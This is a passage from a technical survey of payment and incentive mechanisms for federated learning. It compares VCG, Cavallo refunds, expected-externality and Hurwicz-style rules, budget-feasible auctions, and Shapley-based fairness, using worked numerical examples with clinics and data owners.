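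### Charging users the model's full value

Cong and colleagues avoid these results by assuming that the coordinator can charge each user the model's full value. The demand side then brings in all the revenue the model could earn, and Procurement-VCG can divide it among the suppliers. Crémer and McLean showed in 1985 how a seller could charge full value when buyers' values are correlated. Myerson and Satterthwaite, and Krishna and Perry, assume independent values, so their theorems don't apply.

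The method uses side bets. Suppose a model is worth either 20 or 40 to each of two clinics, and their values match 80% of the time. If the coordinator charges each clinic the value it reports, a clinic with a value of 40 can claim 20 and save 20. So the coordinator adds a bet for any clinic that claims 20. The clinic receives 7 if the other also claims 20, and pays 28 if the other claims 40. If the other clinic reports honestly, the bet is worth an average of 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 28 = 0 to a clinic whose value is 20. For a clinic whose value is really 40, it is worth 0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 28 = −21, which outweighs the 20 saved by lying. Honest clinics therefore pay their full value on average.

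But one time in five, an honest clinic with a value of 20 pays 48 for the model. It will take part only if it judges the arrangement by its average outcome and can afford the bad one. Weaker correlation requires larger bets. If the clinics' values match only 55% of the time, the bet has to pay at least 90 and cost at least 110, and an honest clinic would owe 130 nearly half the time. If the values are independent, no bet works. Honesty is also a clinic's best choice only if the others are honest. A federation of a few dozen hospitals training its first model together would have little data to estimate the correlation from.

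Clinics may also refuse to participate, because procurement-VCG only guarantees owners a gain of at least zero, and a clinic that stays out can train its own model. The four identical clinics from the beginning have their largest joint gain, 3.61, when they pool 19 units of data. If the coordinator charges them the model's full value, they gain nothing as users. They also gain nothing as suppliers, because if one stopped, the other three could supply all 19 units at the same cost. The coordinator keeps the whole 3.61, so all four clinics would leave, since each could gain 0.81 by training alone.

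### Money that nobody can hand back

A rule can also collect too much. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013) point out in *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* that payments flowing out of the group leave its members worse off. In the earlier example of three owners estimating a number, with data at 0, 0 and 6, the payments came to 8 + 2 + 2 = 12. The owners' losses from error already total 24, so the payments increase their total loss by half.

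Returning the 12 in equal shares of 4 would ruin the incentive to report truthfully. If owner 3 reported 6, its loss plus payment, after the refund, would be 24 − 4 = 20. If it reported 9, its loss plus payment would rise to 27, but the total collected would also rise to 27, making its refund 9. Exaggerating would therefore leave it with a net loss of 18 instead of 20.

A refund preserves the incentive to report honestly only if it doesn't depend on the recipient's own report. Such a refund exists here because the total collected always equals one sixth of the sum of the squared differences between each pair of reports, in this case (0 + 36 + 36)/6 = 12. The server can give each pair's share of this total to the owner outside the pair, so owners 1 and 2 receive 6 each and owner 3 receives nothing. After these refunds, owner 3 pays a net 8 and the other two gain a net 4 each. Honesty remains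 a dominant strategy, and no money is left over.

This depends on every owner's loss being a squared distance and on a unit of loss being worth one unit of money to everyone. If owners can also differ in how much they care about errors, and only they know how much, the total no longer splits into parts that each leave out at least one owner.

Green and Laffont proved in the 1970s that this failure is the general rule. If participants may attach any values to the outcomes, no rule is truthful in the dominant-strategy sense, efficient and exactly balanced for every set of reports. Two clinics are enough to see why. Suppose they can build a model that costs 30, and each clinic's value can be any number from 0 to 50. Consider four of the possible cases:

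| Clinic 1's value | Clinic 2's value | Build? | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | No | 0 |
| 25 | 10 | Yes | 5 |
| 10 | 25 | Yes | 5 |
| 25 | 25 | Yes | 20 |

Because the possible values have no gaps, Holmström's result means the rule must have the Groves form. Each clinic's gain is then the joint surplus minus an amount that depends only on the other clinic's report. The two gains add up to twice the surplus minus both amounts. For the budget to balance, the gains must add up to the surplus, so the two amounts must also add up to the surplus in every case.

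The two cases where the clinics' values match involve the same four amounts as the two where they differ, one for each report that each clinic can make. For the budget to balance in all four cases, the surpluses in each pair would therefore have to add up to the same total. They add up to 0 + 20 = 20 when the values match and 5 + 5 = 10 when they differ, so no choice of amounts works. If the server never runs a deficit, it must collect at least 10 too much over the two cases where the values differ.

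Yi, Wang and Li (2018) show in *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments* that, when values are unrestricted, no truthful and efficient rule always keeps the leftover within a given limit. This holds even if the limit grows with the values that participants get from the chosen outcome, however fast it grows.

If no outcome can harm anyone, Clarke's rule never collects more than the chosen outcome is worth to the group. Even then, the imbalance may have no fixed limit. Yi and colleagues give an example in which three participants compete for two identical items, such as places on a shared computing cluster. If the items are worth θ, 2θ and 3θ to them, the unavoidable imbalance grows in proportion to θ, so a group with more at stake must be prepared to lose more.

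## What can be given up to balance the budget

No rule can always be truthful in dominant strategies, efficient and exactly budget-balanced, so a federation has to relax at least one of these requirements. It can accept a small surplus, weaken the guarantee of truthful reporting, or choose a less efficient outcome.

### Returning part of the leftover

A federation can keep honest reporting a dominant strategy and still achieve the largest surplus if it tolerates some waste. Suppose three clinics want one free slot on a shared computing cluster, worth 4, 3 and 2 to them. The clinic with the highest value wins and pays 3, but no seller receives the money. Guo (2009), in a lecture on *Worst-Case Optimal Redistribution of VCG Payments in Multi-Unit Auctions*, uses this auction to show that splitting the payment equally among the clinics would again reward false reports, because a losing clinic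 could raise its refund by bidding higher.

*Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (Cavallo, 2006) proposes a refund that its recipient can't influence. For each participant, the coordinator finds the lowest total it could have collected if only that participant's report had been different, and refunds them 1/n of that amount, where n is the number of participants. In the auction, the total could have fallen to 2 if either of the two highest bidders had claimed nothing, so each of them gets 2/3. The clinic with the lowest value couldn't have brought the total below 3, so it gets 1. The clinics recover 2.33 of the 3. The refunds can never exceed the money collected, because each is at most 1/n of the actual total.

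Cavallo's rule can also be applied to the three owners who estimate a number from data at 0, 0 and 6, and whose VCG payments total 12. Owner 1 could have lowered that total to 9 by reporting 3, so it receives a third of 9, which is 3. Owner 2 receives the same amount. Owner 3 could have lowered the total to zero by reporting 0, so it receives nothing. The rule therefore returns 6 of the 12. The pairwise refund described earlier returned all 12, but it relied on every loss being a squared distance, whereas Cavallo's rule needs only a list of the reports each owner might make.

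It fails completely when the decision is whether to build a shared model. In the example of three clinics that value a model at 18, 9 and 7, Clarke's scheme charges the first clinic an extra 4. But either of the other two could have claimed a value so high that the first clinic's report no longer mattered, and the first clinic could have stopped the project by claiming 10. In each case nobody would pay anything extra, so the lowest possible total is zero, and so is every refund. This is a serious gap for federated learning, where the members have to make this decision.

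Refunds work best when many participants compete for a few things. If 50 clinics compete for two identical slots, the winners each pay the third-highest value. The 47 clinics with lower values can't lower the price, so each gets back a full fiftieth of the money, and Cavallo's rule returns at least 94%. Guo and Conitzer (2009) looked for rules that return as much as possible in the worst case. With 50 bidders and two items, rules of this kind now return all but about a millionth of the money.

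These results show that a truthful and efficient rule without a deficit doesn't have to collect the full VCG payments, contrary to a common belief that *Handling Self-Interest in Groups, with Minimal Cost* (2006) also disputes. Guo and colleagues add that participants can do better still if they don't insist on the best outcome. For example, the coordinator could pick one of the three owners at random, ignore its data, and give it whatever the other two pay. Honesty remains a dominant strategy, and no money is left over. If the coordinator ignores owner 1 or 2, the estimate is 3 and the losses total 27. If it ignores owner 3, the estimate is 0 and the losses total 36. The average loss is 30, which equals the combined total under Cavallo's rule, where the losses are 24 and the owners forfeit 6.

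### Honesty on average

A federation can balance its budget exactly and still choose the best outcome if honesty only has to be best on average, when the others are honest too. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, give this freedom as one reason for adopting the weaker standard. The classic rule is the *expected-externality mechanism*, which Kenneth Arrow published in 1979, as did Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet. VCG pays participants according to how their reports affect the others' actual reported payoffs. The expected-externality mechanism instead uses the payoffs the others can expect, calculated from a shared belief about their likely values:

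payment to i = E(i) − average of E(j) over all the other participants

Here E(i) is the total payoff the others can expect, given i's report. The payments sum to zero because each E(i) is added to i's payment and subtracted, in shares, from the others' payments.

Suppose the two clinics can build a model for 30, and everyone believes that each clinic's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. They split the cost equally and build if their values add up to at least 30. If clinic 1 reports 25, they build whenever clinic 2's value is at least 5. That happens 90% of the time, and clinic 2 then gains 12.5 on average after paying its 15, so E(1) is 11.25. If clinic 2 reports 10, E(2) is 12 by the same calculation. Clinic 1 therefore also pays clinic 2 the difference of 0.75. Clinic 1 pays 15.75 overall and clinic 2 pays 14.25, which add up to exactly 30.

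Clinic 1's expected payoff is its own gain plus clinic 2's expected gain, minus E(2), which clinic 1 can't influence. It therefore wants the decision that is best for the two clinics together, and honest reporting leads to that decision.

However, some clinics would rather not join. A clinic that places no value on the model expects the group to build it 40% of the time, which costs the clinic 6 on average. It receives E = 10 and pays an average of 10.9, so it expects to lose 6.9. Only clinics that value the model at about 13 or more expect to gain. Krishna and Perry's result means that no other efficient rule can make every clinic willing to join while covering the cost, because values can be as low as zero. When VCG payments leave a surplus on average, lump sums can make everyone willing to join and still balance the budget exactly.

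The rule also depends on the shared belief being right. Suppose clinic 1 values the model at 25 and privately knows that clinic 2's value is at least 20. The clinics will then build the model as long as clinic 1 reports at least 10. E(1) is highest, at 12.25, for a report of 15, so clinic 1 gains 1 by reporting 15 instead of 25. Under VCG payments, a clinic's best report doesn't depend on what it knows about the others.

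### A good equilibrium instead of honest reports

Another approach is to have each member send a message instead of reporting what the model is worth to them. A rule turns the messages into an outcome and payments so that the best outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Groves and John Ledyard published a rule of this kind in 1977, but it could leave some participants worse off than if they stayed out. Leonid Hurwicz solved that problem in 1979 with a mechanism in which participants are arranged in a circle, and each one requests a quantity of the public good and names a price. The group gets the average of the quantities requested. For each unit, a participant pays an equal share of the cost, adjusted by the difference between two neighbours' prices. Participants also pay a fine if their requested quantity differs from their neighbour's, and the fine goes to another participant, so the budget always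 balances.

Tang and Wong (2021), in *An Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, use a simpler version without the fine. The organisations have to agree on how many rounds to train within a deadline. More rounds improve the model for all of them, but require each of them to buy and run more computing power. Each organisation sends the server a requested number of rounds and a price message, and the server applies two formulas:

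rounds = average of the requests

payment to an organisation = rounds × (price message of the next organisation in the circle − price message of the one after that)

For example, suppose that r rounds give three clinics gains of (10r − r²/2)/100, (20r − r²/2)/100 and (60r − r²/2)/100 after their own computing costs. Left alone, they would want 10, 20 and 60 rounds. Their joint gain is largest at 30 rounds, and the following messages support that number:

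| Clinic | Rounds it would choose without payments | Price message | Payment per round | Payment for 30 rounds | Gain after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.10 | −0.30 | −9 | 4.5 |

Clinic 3, which benefits most from training, pays the other two to train for longer than they otherwise would. At these prices all three prefer 30 rounds, so none wants to change its request.

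A clinic's price message never affects its own payment, so the clinic can't use it to lower its own price, but it also has no incentive to send the right message. Tang and Wong prove that every Nash equilibrium gives the largest surplus, but their proof assumes that a single organisation can always move the average request to the number it prefers. This can fail because requests can't be negative or exceed the number of rounds that fit before the deadline. Suppose the limit is 60, all price messages are zero, clinics 1 and 2 request no rounds, and clinic 3 requests 60. The average is 20, which suits clinic 2. Clinic 1 wants fewer rounds and clinic 3 wants more, but both have already made the most extreme request allowed. This is therefore also an equilibrium, but its joint gain is 12 instead of the maximum of 13.5.

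The equilibrium definition assumes that the organisations know one another's costs and benefits. Tang and Wong provide an algorithm for the realistic case where they don't. In each step, the organisations see all the current messages, move their requests towards what they would prefer at those prices, and adjust their price messages to discourage requests above a neighbour's. The algorithm converges to the efficient equilibrium if everyone follows it, but an organisation can gain by deviating. If clinic 3 behaves as though it wanted 30 rounds instead of 60, the algorithm settles on 20 rounds and charges the clinic only 0.10 per round. The clinic's gain rises from 4.5 to 8, while the joint gain falls to 12.

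Tang and Wong also prove that nobody loses by taking part, but they compare taking part with having no model, not with training alone.

*A Blockchain-Empowered Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Tang, Peng and Wong, 2024), an extended version, addresses what happens after the agreement. The organisations pay one another per round actually completed, at the agreed prices. Each organisation's gain is largest at the agreed number of rounds, so none gains by secretly using slower computers and holding up the rest. For organisations that don't trust a coordinator, a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, replaces the server. In a test on the Ethereum blockchain software, ten organisations took 1.11 hours to agree, while training might take one to ten days.

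### Nearly honest updates

The rules so far deal with decisions that a federation makes before training. During training, owners with unusual data can gain by exaggerating their updates, and the weighted VCG payment that deters this leaves money with the server. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, balance the budget in every round by charging for the size of an update:

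payment by owner i = C × (squared length of i's update − average squared length of the others' updates)

The squared length of an update is the sum of the squares of its numbers. Any extra charge to one owner goes to the others, so the payments sum to zero. The server can calculate them from messages it already has.

The rule deters exaggeration because the charge grows with the square of the distortion, while the benefit grows at most in proportion to it. Suppose that distorting an update by one unit of length can raise an owner's reward by at most 0.02, and that C is 0.2. An owner that doubles an update of length 1 gains at most 0.02 and pays an extra 0.2 × (4 − 1) = 0.6. A distortion of length d costs at least 0.2d² and brings in at most 0.02d, so only distortions smaller than 0.1 can be profitable. Raising C lowers this limit but increases all the payments.

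In the averaging example, when the shared estimate is 2, the owners' honest updates are 4, 4 and −8. Owner 3 pays C × (64 − 16) = 48C, and the other two receive 24C each. If C is 1/6, owner 3 pays 8 and the others get 4 each, which are exactly the VCG payments after the full pairwise refund. But if C is constant, owner 3 pays this again every round while the estimate stays near 2, even though it has been honest. Chakarov and colleagues give upper limits on such payments, but do not guarantee that an owner with unusual data will gain from joining.

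They also assume that owners misreport only by enlarging their updates or adding random noise to them. But the rule rewards an owner for sending an update of all zeros. With the figures above, an owner whose honest update has length 1 would give up influence worth at most 0.02 and improve its payment by 0.2. The rule therefore needs a separate check that owners are really training.

The theorem limits an owner's total gain from cheating to √2 × L × G × ε/N, where N is the number of owners, L measures how strongly an owner's reward depends on the model, ε is the largest distortion that can still be worthwhile in a round, and G is a sum over all the rounds. When the learning rate (the size of each training step) is small, a term in G grows by a factor of about 1.4 for each remaining round. Over 50 rounds that growth exceeds a factor of 30 million, and the theorem's values of C grow in the same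 way, so the guarantee is of little use for long training runs.

The experiments used a small constant C instead. Chakarov and colleagues divided the data among three owners, one of which multiplied its updates by up to 3. Two of the tasks were recognising handwritten characters from the FEMNIST dataset and predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays. On both, exaggerating raised the owner's utility when there were no payments, but with the larger values of C they tried, its utility fell as it exaggerated more. On a third task, judging the sentiment of tweets, exaggerating barely raised its utility even without payments. The results are encouraging because the tests used neural networks, which fall outside the theorem's assumption of bowl-shaped losses. But the dishonest owner followed one fixed strategy throughout each run, whereas a real cheat could vary its behaviour from round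 to round.

Chen and Wang remove the server as well. In their setting, each participant keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges it with a few neighbours. After each step, two neighbours calculate a number for each of them:

D = squared length of (new model − 2 × current model + previous model)

D measures how abruptly a participant's model has changed course, and exaggerating an update makes it larger. Of two neighbours, the one with the larger D pays the other C times the difference. Both already hold all the models in the formula, so each can check the amount.

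The main improvement is a limit on the total gain from cheating that holds however long training lasts. Chen and Wang make C grow over time while the training steps shrink, so the most a participant can gain in round t falls slightly faster than 1/t. With the rates from their FEMNIST experiment, it falls as 1/t^1.06, and the total over infinitely many rounds is at most 18 times the first round's limit. The amount of distortion worth making also shrinks towards zero, so the shared model still converges to the one honest updates would have produced. This requires convex losses, which again excludes neural networks. A tighter limit on cheating also requires larger payments, which Chen and Wang acknowledge may make participation uneconomic for some.

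Chen and Wang tested the rule on FEMNIST and Shakespeare with five participants in a ring, two of which cheated by exaggerating their updates or adding noise. Without payments, cheating raised the cheats' average utility, increased the training loss and reduced the model's accuracy on new data. With large enough payments, honesty became the cheats' best choice, and the model recovered part of the lost performance. The theorem covers only one cheat among honest neighbours, so the success against two goes beyond what it proves. Chen and Wang argue that participants wouldn't shrink their updates because their own models would suffer, but concede that someone out to disrupt the training could collect payments by doing so.

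### A fixed budget instead of the largest surplus

Many papers on federated learning call a mechanism "budget feasible" if its payments never exceed a limit set in advance. Budget balance instead compares the payments with the money coming in. A server that pays three hospitals 90 in total and earns 130 satisfies weak budget balance but exceeds a spending limit of 60. If it spends 60 on a model that earns 50, it stays within the limit but loses 10.

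A spending limit usually rules out VCG payments, because nobody knows their total until the owners have reported. Yaron Singer showed in 2010 how a buyer can keep honest reporting a dominant strategy under a fixed budget by buying from a less valuable group than the best possible one. In the simplest case, where all sellers are equally useful, the buyer ranks them by claimed cost and finds the largest k for which the k-th seller's claim is at most the budget divided by k. It buys from the first k sellers and pays each the lower of that share and the next seller's claim.

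Suppose a server has a budget of 40 for updates from five phones with costs of 5, 8, 12, 14 and 30. The third phone's cost is below 40/3, but the fourth's is above 40/4, so the server hires the cheapest three and pays each of them 13.33. If one of these three claimed more than 13.33, it would not be hired, and if it claimed less, it would still be paid 13.33. The phone with a cost of 14 could get hired by claiming 11, but it would be paid only 12. If the server had known the costs, it could have hired four phones for 39 by paying each its cost. VCG payments for the cheapest three would have been 14 each, or 42, which is over the budget.

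Liu, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, extend this rule to several servers that pool their budgets. Each phone has a reputation score based on its past work, and each server can take only a few phones from any one group, such as phones that share a wireless channel or have similar data. The auction ranks the phones by claimed cost per unit of reputation. It adds them in that order and keeps recalculating the highest total reputation that the servers could hire within the group limits. It stops when the next phone's cost per unit, multiplied by this total, would exceed the budget. The payment rule is then

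payment = reputation × the lower of (next phone's cost per unit, budget / total reputation hired)

Liu and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy, that no phone loses by taking part, and that payments stay within the budget, but the auction gives up some quality. Buyers that knew every cost could obtain at most 2 + (highest reputation / lowest reputation) times as much total reputation. If the best phone's reputation is twice the worst's, the auction secures at least a quarter of the maximum. The guarantee is much weaker when each server has to stay within its own budget. The auction then groups phones with similar reputations, runs a separate procedure on each group, and picks one result at random. With five servers and the settings from the experiments, the guarantee can be as low as 1/110 of the maximum, on average.

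The measured results were much better than that. In simulations with 120 phones, the two auctions obtained about 824% more total reputation than the alternatives and improved model accuracy by about 57% on average. Neither alternative was a strong competitor, since one was an auction designed for a single server and the other offered phones random prices. Total reputation is also only a rough measure of value, because two phones with nearly identical data count as twice as useful as one unless the group limits happen to separate them.

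A server can also apply the limit to its average spending over many rounds, as in the online VCG auctions of Leijie Wu and colleagues (2022). It can do this by keeping a tally of its overspending and favouring cheaper owners when the tally is high. If the server fixes the tally before anyone bids, an owner still can't gain by misreporting within that round. But an owner that expects to bid again has to consider how its bid will affect the tally in later rounds.

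The budget rule also works when owners sell privacy. Under differential privacy, an owner adds random noise to its update, and a number called epsilon limits how much the update can reveal about any record. A higher epsilon means less noise and less privacy. In *Privacy as Commodity*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) let owners state the value they place on a unit of epsilon, then hire the k owners with the lowest stated values at the same kind of equal-share price. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, and the payments stay within the budget.

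But the rule sets epsilon at 1/(n − k), where n is the number of owners and k is the number of winners, and that leaves very little useful information in each update. With 100 owners and 50 winners, epsilon is 0.02. At a typical setting, the standard formula then requires noise more than 200 times as large as the most any one record can change the update.

Sun and colleagues therefore also train a neural network to set epsilon and the payments, and scale the payments down whenever they exceed the budget, so the spending limit always holds. Training penalises the network when an owner could have gained by lying or received less than its cost, but either could still happen with a new set of bids.

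## Fair shares: marginal contribution against average contribution

A truthful rule that stays within its budget can still fail if owners think it unfair and leave. They may also disagree about what fairness means. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) criticises the field for doing too little to reconcile people when several definitions apply at once.

Work on payments uses three main definitions of fairness. *Equal pay for equal data* means that owners who supply equally good data receive the same price, whatever the data cost them. *Reward for contribution* means that an owner who adds more to the model receives more. The third definition requires that no owner ends up worse off than by training alone. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gaps Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, go further and aim for a similar gap, for every owner,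 between the shared model and the best model that owner could train alone. Their algorithm adjusts the model, not the payments.

These ideas can conflict, as in the example of the three hospitals. When their datasets are substitutes, the VCG rule pays each hospital 30, which is equal pay for equal data. Their costs differ, though, so they gain 20, 10 and 5, and hospital C could complain that it gains the least. When all three are essential, each gains 75, but the payments are 85, 95 and 100, so hospital A could complain that it is paid the least.

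VCG gains are marginal contributions, while the Shapley value averages an owner's contribution over every order of joining. With substitutes, hospital A adds 50 to the surplus if it joins first, 30 if it joins second and 20 if it joins last. Each position is equally likely, so A's Shapley value is 33.3. If the server refunds each hospital's cost and adds its Shapley value, the payments compare with VCG as follows:

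| | Substitutes: VCG | Substitutes: Shapley | All essential: VCG | All essential: Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to A | 30 | 43.3 | 85 | 35 |
| Payment to B | 30 | 43.3 | 95 | 45 |
| Payment to C | 30 | 43.3 | 100 | 50 |
| Left for the server | 40 | 0 | −150 | 0 |

Shapley values always add up to the whole surplus, so the payments equal the revenue, but owners may now gain by lying. When all three hospitals are essential, C's honest gain is 25. If C claims a cost of 40 instead of its true 25, the reported surplus falls to 60 and C's share of it to 20, but the server reimburses the claimed 40. C receives 60 and gains 35.

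### Two owners with the same data

Average and marginal contributions differ most when data is redundant. Suppose A and B hold identical copies of a dataset. The model earns 60 with one copy or both, and supplying the data costs A 10 and B 20. The server trains with A's copy, for a surplus of 50. Without A it would use B's copy, for a surplus of 40, so A's marginal contribution is 10. B's is 0, because the surplus would still be 50 without B. Under VCG, the server pays A 20 and B nothing, and keeps 40.

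The Shapley values average what A and B each add over the two possible joining orders. If A joins first, it adds 50 and B adds nothing. If B joins first, it adds 40 and A adds 10. The averages are 30 for A and 20 for B. The server pays A 40 and B 20, and keeps nothing.

B has some reason to think that zero is unfair. Its data is as good as A's, and the server would have paid B 60 if A had stayed away. B's offer also saves the server 40, because without it the VCG payment to A would be 60 instead of 20. The server keeps all of that saving. If A and B both had a cost of 10, neither would gain anything, even though the model needs one of them.

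However, B supplies nothing and spends nothing, and paying for unused copies encourages people to make them. Suppose A registers its dataset under two names. Under the Shapley rule, A's total gain rises from 30 to 36.7 and B's falls from 20 to 13.3. Under VCG, the second name would make the first replaceable, so A's gain would fall from 10 to zero. B could also raise its Shapley value by lying. If it claimed a cost of 12, it would appear to add 48 when it joined first, which would raise its share from 20 to 24, whereas under VCG it would still gain nothing.

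The Shapley shares also depend on who counts as a contributor. The calculation above leaves out the server, although there may be no revenue without the server's customers. If the server counts as a third, essential participant, its share is 31.7, A's is 11.7 and B's is 6.7, a third of B's earlier share.

A payment of zero is easier to defend if B has spent nothing before the server makes its choice. If B had already paid lawyers and engineers, it would be worse off for having offered its data. The VCG guarantee that nobody loses covers only costs that an owner incurs after the server selects it.

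### Adding fairness to VCG payments

In their 2020 paper, Cong and colleagues try to make VCG payments fairer without giving up truthfulness. Their rule, FVCG, adds two terms:

payment to i = VCG payment + h(the other owners' reports) + g(i's reported data quality)

The term h keeps truthful reporting a dominant strategy, as in the Groves form. The term g keeps it dominant only if nobody can overstate quality, which the model assumes.

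The server chooses h and g to minimize an unfairness function. In the simulations, this function is the variance of q/(q + p) across owners, where q is the quality of an owner's data and p is the owner's payment. It is zero only when every owner receives the same payment per unit of data quality. The federation's designer could use a different function.

No general formula gives the best h and g, so Cong and colleagues train neural networks to approximate them. One small network calculates h, and another calculates g. The network for g has no negative weights, which ensures that its output rises with quality. Every owner's payment uses the same two networks, which is itself a form of equal treatment. Training then repeats these steps:

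1. Draw random qualities and costs for the owners from an assumed distribution.
2. Calculate the VCG payments and add the networks' outputs.
3. Add up three penalties, with weights of 0.4 for unfairness, 0.3 for payments that leave owners worse off than staying out, and 0.3 for payments that exceed the revenue.
4. Adjust the networks to lower the total penalty.

This needs no real data, and in the simulation the total penalty settled after 120 repetitions.

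In one test, each of the ten simulated owners held one unit of data, at costs from 0.1 to 1.0. The server accepted the six cheapest and paid each of them 1.01, whether their cost was 0.1 or 0.6. Of that, 0.67 was the VCG payment and the rest was an adjustment. The four rejected owners received 0.34 each. The server paid out about 7.4 of its 7.7 in revenue, compared with 4.0 under the VCG payments alone, so the adjustments used up most of the profit it would otherwise have made.

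Paying rejected owners partly addresses the complaint of the redundant owner B. But it also pays owners for registering, so someone who could register many identities would be paid many times.

In the test where payments exceeded revenue by 0.40, every owner had a cost of 0.8 per unit of data and held between 0.5 and 5 units. The server bought only 3.9 units, because each further unit would have added less than 0.8 to revenue. Since the owners' costs were equal, it accepted them in the order they came, which put those with the least data first. An owner with 1.5 units received 1.55, while an owner with 5 units received 0.36 because the server had already bought enough.

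This test has the highest unfairness score of the eight that Cong and colleagues report, yet the owners' gains were almost equal. Because so many rivals had equally low costs, the VCG payment just covered each accepted owner's cost, and every owner, accepted or not, gained only the adjustment of about 0.35. The outcome was very unfair if owners compare prices, but almost perfectly fair if they compare gains.

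The unfairness score was above zero in every test. A score of zero would require paying the same price per unit for all the data the owners hold, including data the server rejects. In the test with costs of 0.8, that price would have to be at least 0.8, or the accepted owners would lose money. The owners held 27.5 units, so payments would total at least 22, but revenue was about 6.2. Cong and colleagues note that such a payment structure can't both keep every owner willing to take part and stay within the revenue. They caution that the revenue, cost and quality figures are hypothetical and that the results don't apply directly to real federations.

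The 2024 revision drops the two adjustment terms, but in its simulation the price per unit was still almost the same for all ten suppliers, even though their capacities and costs were very different and their total payments varied widely. Cong and colleagues call this "equal pay for equal work". Their explanation is that a supplier's payment depends on the other suppliers' reports, and each supplier's influence evens out as the number of suppliers grows.

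The result depends heavily on the simulated costs. Each supplier's first unit cost almost nothing and later units cost progressively more, so the best plan was to buy some data from everyone. Revenue also depended only on the total amount of data, so units from different suppliers were interchangeable. Two hospitals with different rare cases would be less likely to receive equal prices. Even in the simulation, suppliers with higher costs tended to gain less per unit.

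### Shapley payments among the model's users

When owners use the model themselves, fairness concerns how they split its benefits. Murhekar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *You Get What You Give*, introduced a payment rule for this case:

payment to i = i's Shapley share of the group's total benefit − i's own benefit

Each owner pays the difference between what its model is worth to it and its Shapley share, or receives the difference if the share is larger. The Shapley shares add up to the total benefit, so the payments sum to zero. Each owner bears its own data costs. Murhekar and colleagues call this reciprocal fairness because what an owner receives equals what it contributes. They prove guarantees about the model's accuracy, the surplus and the total amount of data in equilibrium, and in their experiments the rule was fairer and more efficient than the alternatives they tested.

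Alkarmi and colleagues (August 2026) compare this Shapley rule with the refund-and-tax rule in the four-clinic example, a rule they adapted from Hurwicz's mechanism. They prove that the Shapley rule never maximises the surplus when every owner supplies some but not all of its data. At least one owner supplies more than it would under any surplus-maximising plan, and if the owners are identical, the total is too high as well.

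The excess can be large. The four identical clinics do best jointly when they collect 19 units in total. Under the Shapley rule, if they all collect the same amount, they stop at about 11.1 units each, or about 44 in total. Their joint gain is then 3.47, slightly below the 3.51 they would reach without any payments.

The reason is that the average includes small groups that never form. At 11.1 units per clinic, one more unit from a clinic adds 0.027 to the group's benefit if that clinic joins first, when data is scarce. It adds 0.007 if the clinic joins second, 0.003 if third and 0.002 if last. The average is 0.01, which is what the unit costs, so the clinic collects up to 11.1 units. But the other three clinics are already in the federation, so the unit adds only 0.002.

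Alkarmi and colleagues found the same pattern in calculations with three identical owners, at seven cost levels and three rates at which benefits grow with data. The Shapley rule always led to more data and a lower surplus, and the gap was widest where benefits grew fastest. The difference matters most where owners pay to gather new data. Over-collection does not arise for hospitals that already hold a few hundred records and would contribute all of them under either rule.

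### Who stays and who receives their share

When owners are identical, both rules leave everyone at least as well off as training alone. Under the Shapley rule, suppose a clinic collects only as much data as it would alone. It joins first a quarter of the time, and its data then benefits all four clinics equally, so a quarter of their total benefit equals what it would get from training alone. Its contributions in later positions can only add to this, so it can't lose by joining. The four clinics end up with about 0.87 each, compared with 0.81 alone and 0.9025 under the refund-and-tax rule.

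When owners are unequal, they all still participate under the refund-and-tax rule, as long as no owner's data harms another owner. An owner's final gain under this rule depends only on how much useful data it can access, and the best plan always gives it access to at least as much as it would gather alone. The theory also requires that at least three owners benefit from each owner's data.

The Shapley rule can drive owners away when their data is not equally useful. Suppose X's data helps only X, Y's data helps both, and each collects 9 units. The shared model gives X a benefit of 0.947, compared with 0.9 from its own data. If X joins first, it adds 0.9. If Y joins first, Y's data already gives X a benefit of 0.9, so X adds only 0.047. X's Shapley share is the average of the two, 0.474, so it must pay Y 0.474. After its data cost of 0.09, X is left with 0.384, less than half of the 0.81 it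 could get by training alone.

In simulations by Alkarmi and colleagues, an owner could also lose when its data helped another owner a lot but the other owner's data helped it little. An upfront payment could keep owners who would otherwise leave, but the Shapley payments leave no surplus to fund it.

The refund-and-tax rule does not guarantee reciprocity. Alkarmi and colleagues measure reciprocity by dividing each owner's benefit plus payment by its Shapley share and taking the lowest ratio. A ratio of 1 means that every owner receives at least its Shapley share. No balanced rule can do better, because paying one owner more leaves less for another. The Shapley rule always scores 1, while the refund-and-tax rule is certain to do so only when identical owners contribute equal amounts.

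With unequal owners, its score fell to 0.801 in one test of three owners and to 0.678 in another. The ratios of each owner's payment to its Shapley share were 0.995, 1.390 and 0.801 in the first test. In the second, where one owner's data slightly harmed another, they were 0.915, 3.375 and 0.678, so one owner received more than three times its Shapley share and another about two thirds.

A participant can have a low score and still do as well as the others. In the earlier case where one clinic collects 10 units and three collect 3 each, the refund-and-tax rule leaves all four with 0.9025 after costs. But the clinic with 10 units has a Shapley share of 1.22 and a benefit plus payment of 1.0025, so its ratio is 0.82, and it receives too little for the data it supplied.

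Alkarmi and colleagues also tested both rules by training real models on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. Each of three owners held 400 images, spread evenly over the ten digits, and each owner's benefit was the model's actual test accuracy. At a cost of 0.001 per image, every owner gained by staying, and the two rules led to similar accuracy and surplus. At 0.01 per image, some owners would have done better by leaving under the Shapley rule. The Shapley rule produced a slightly more accurate model because the owners supplied more images, but the refund-and-tax rule produced a higher surplus. The Shapley surplus was lower still when the owners who would leave were counted at what they could achieve alone.

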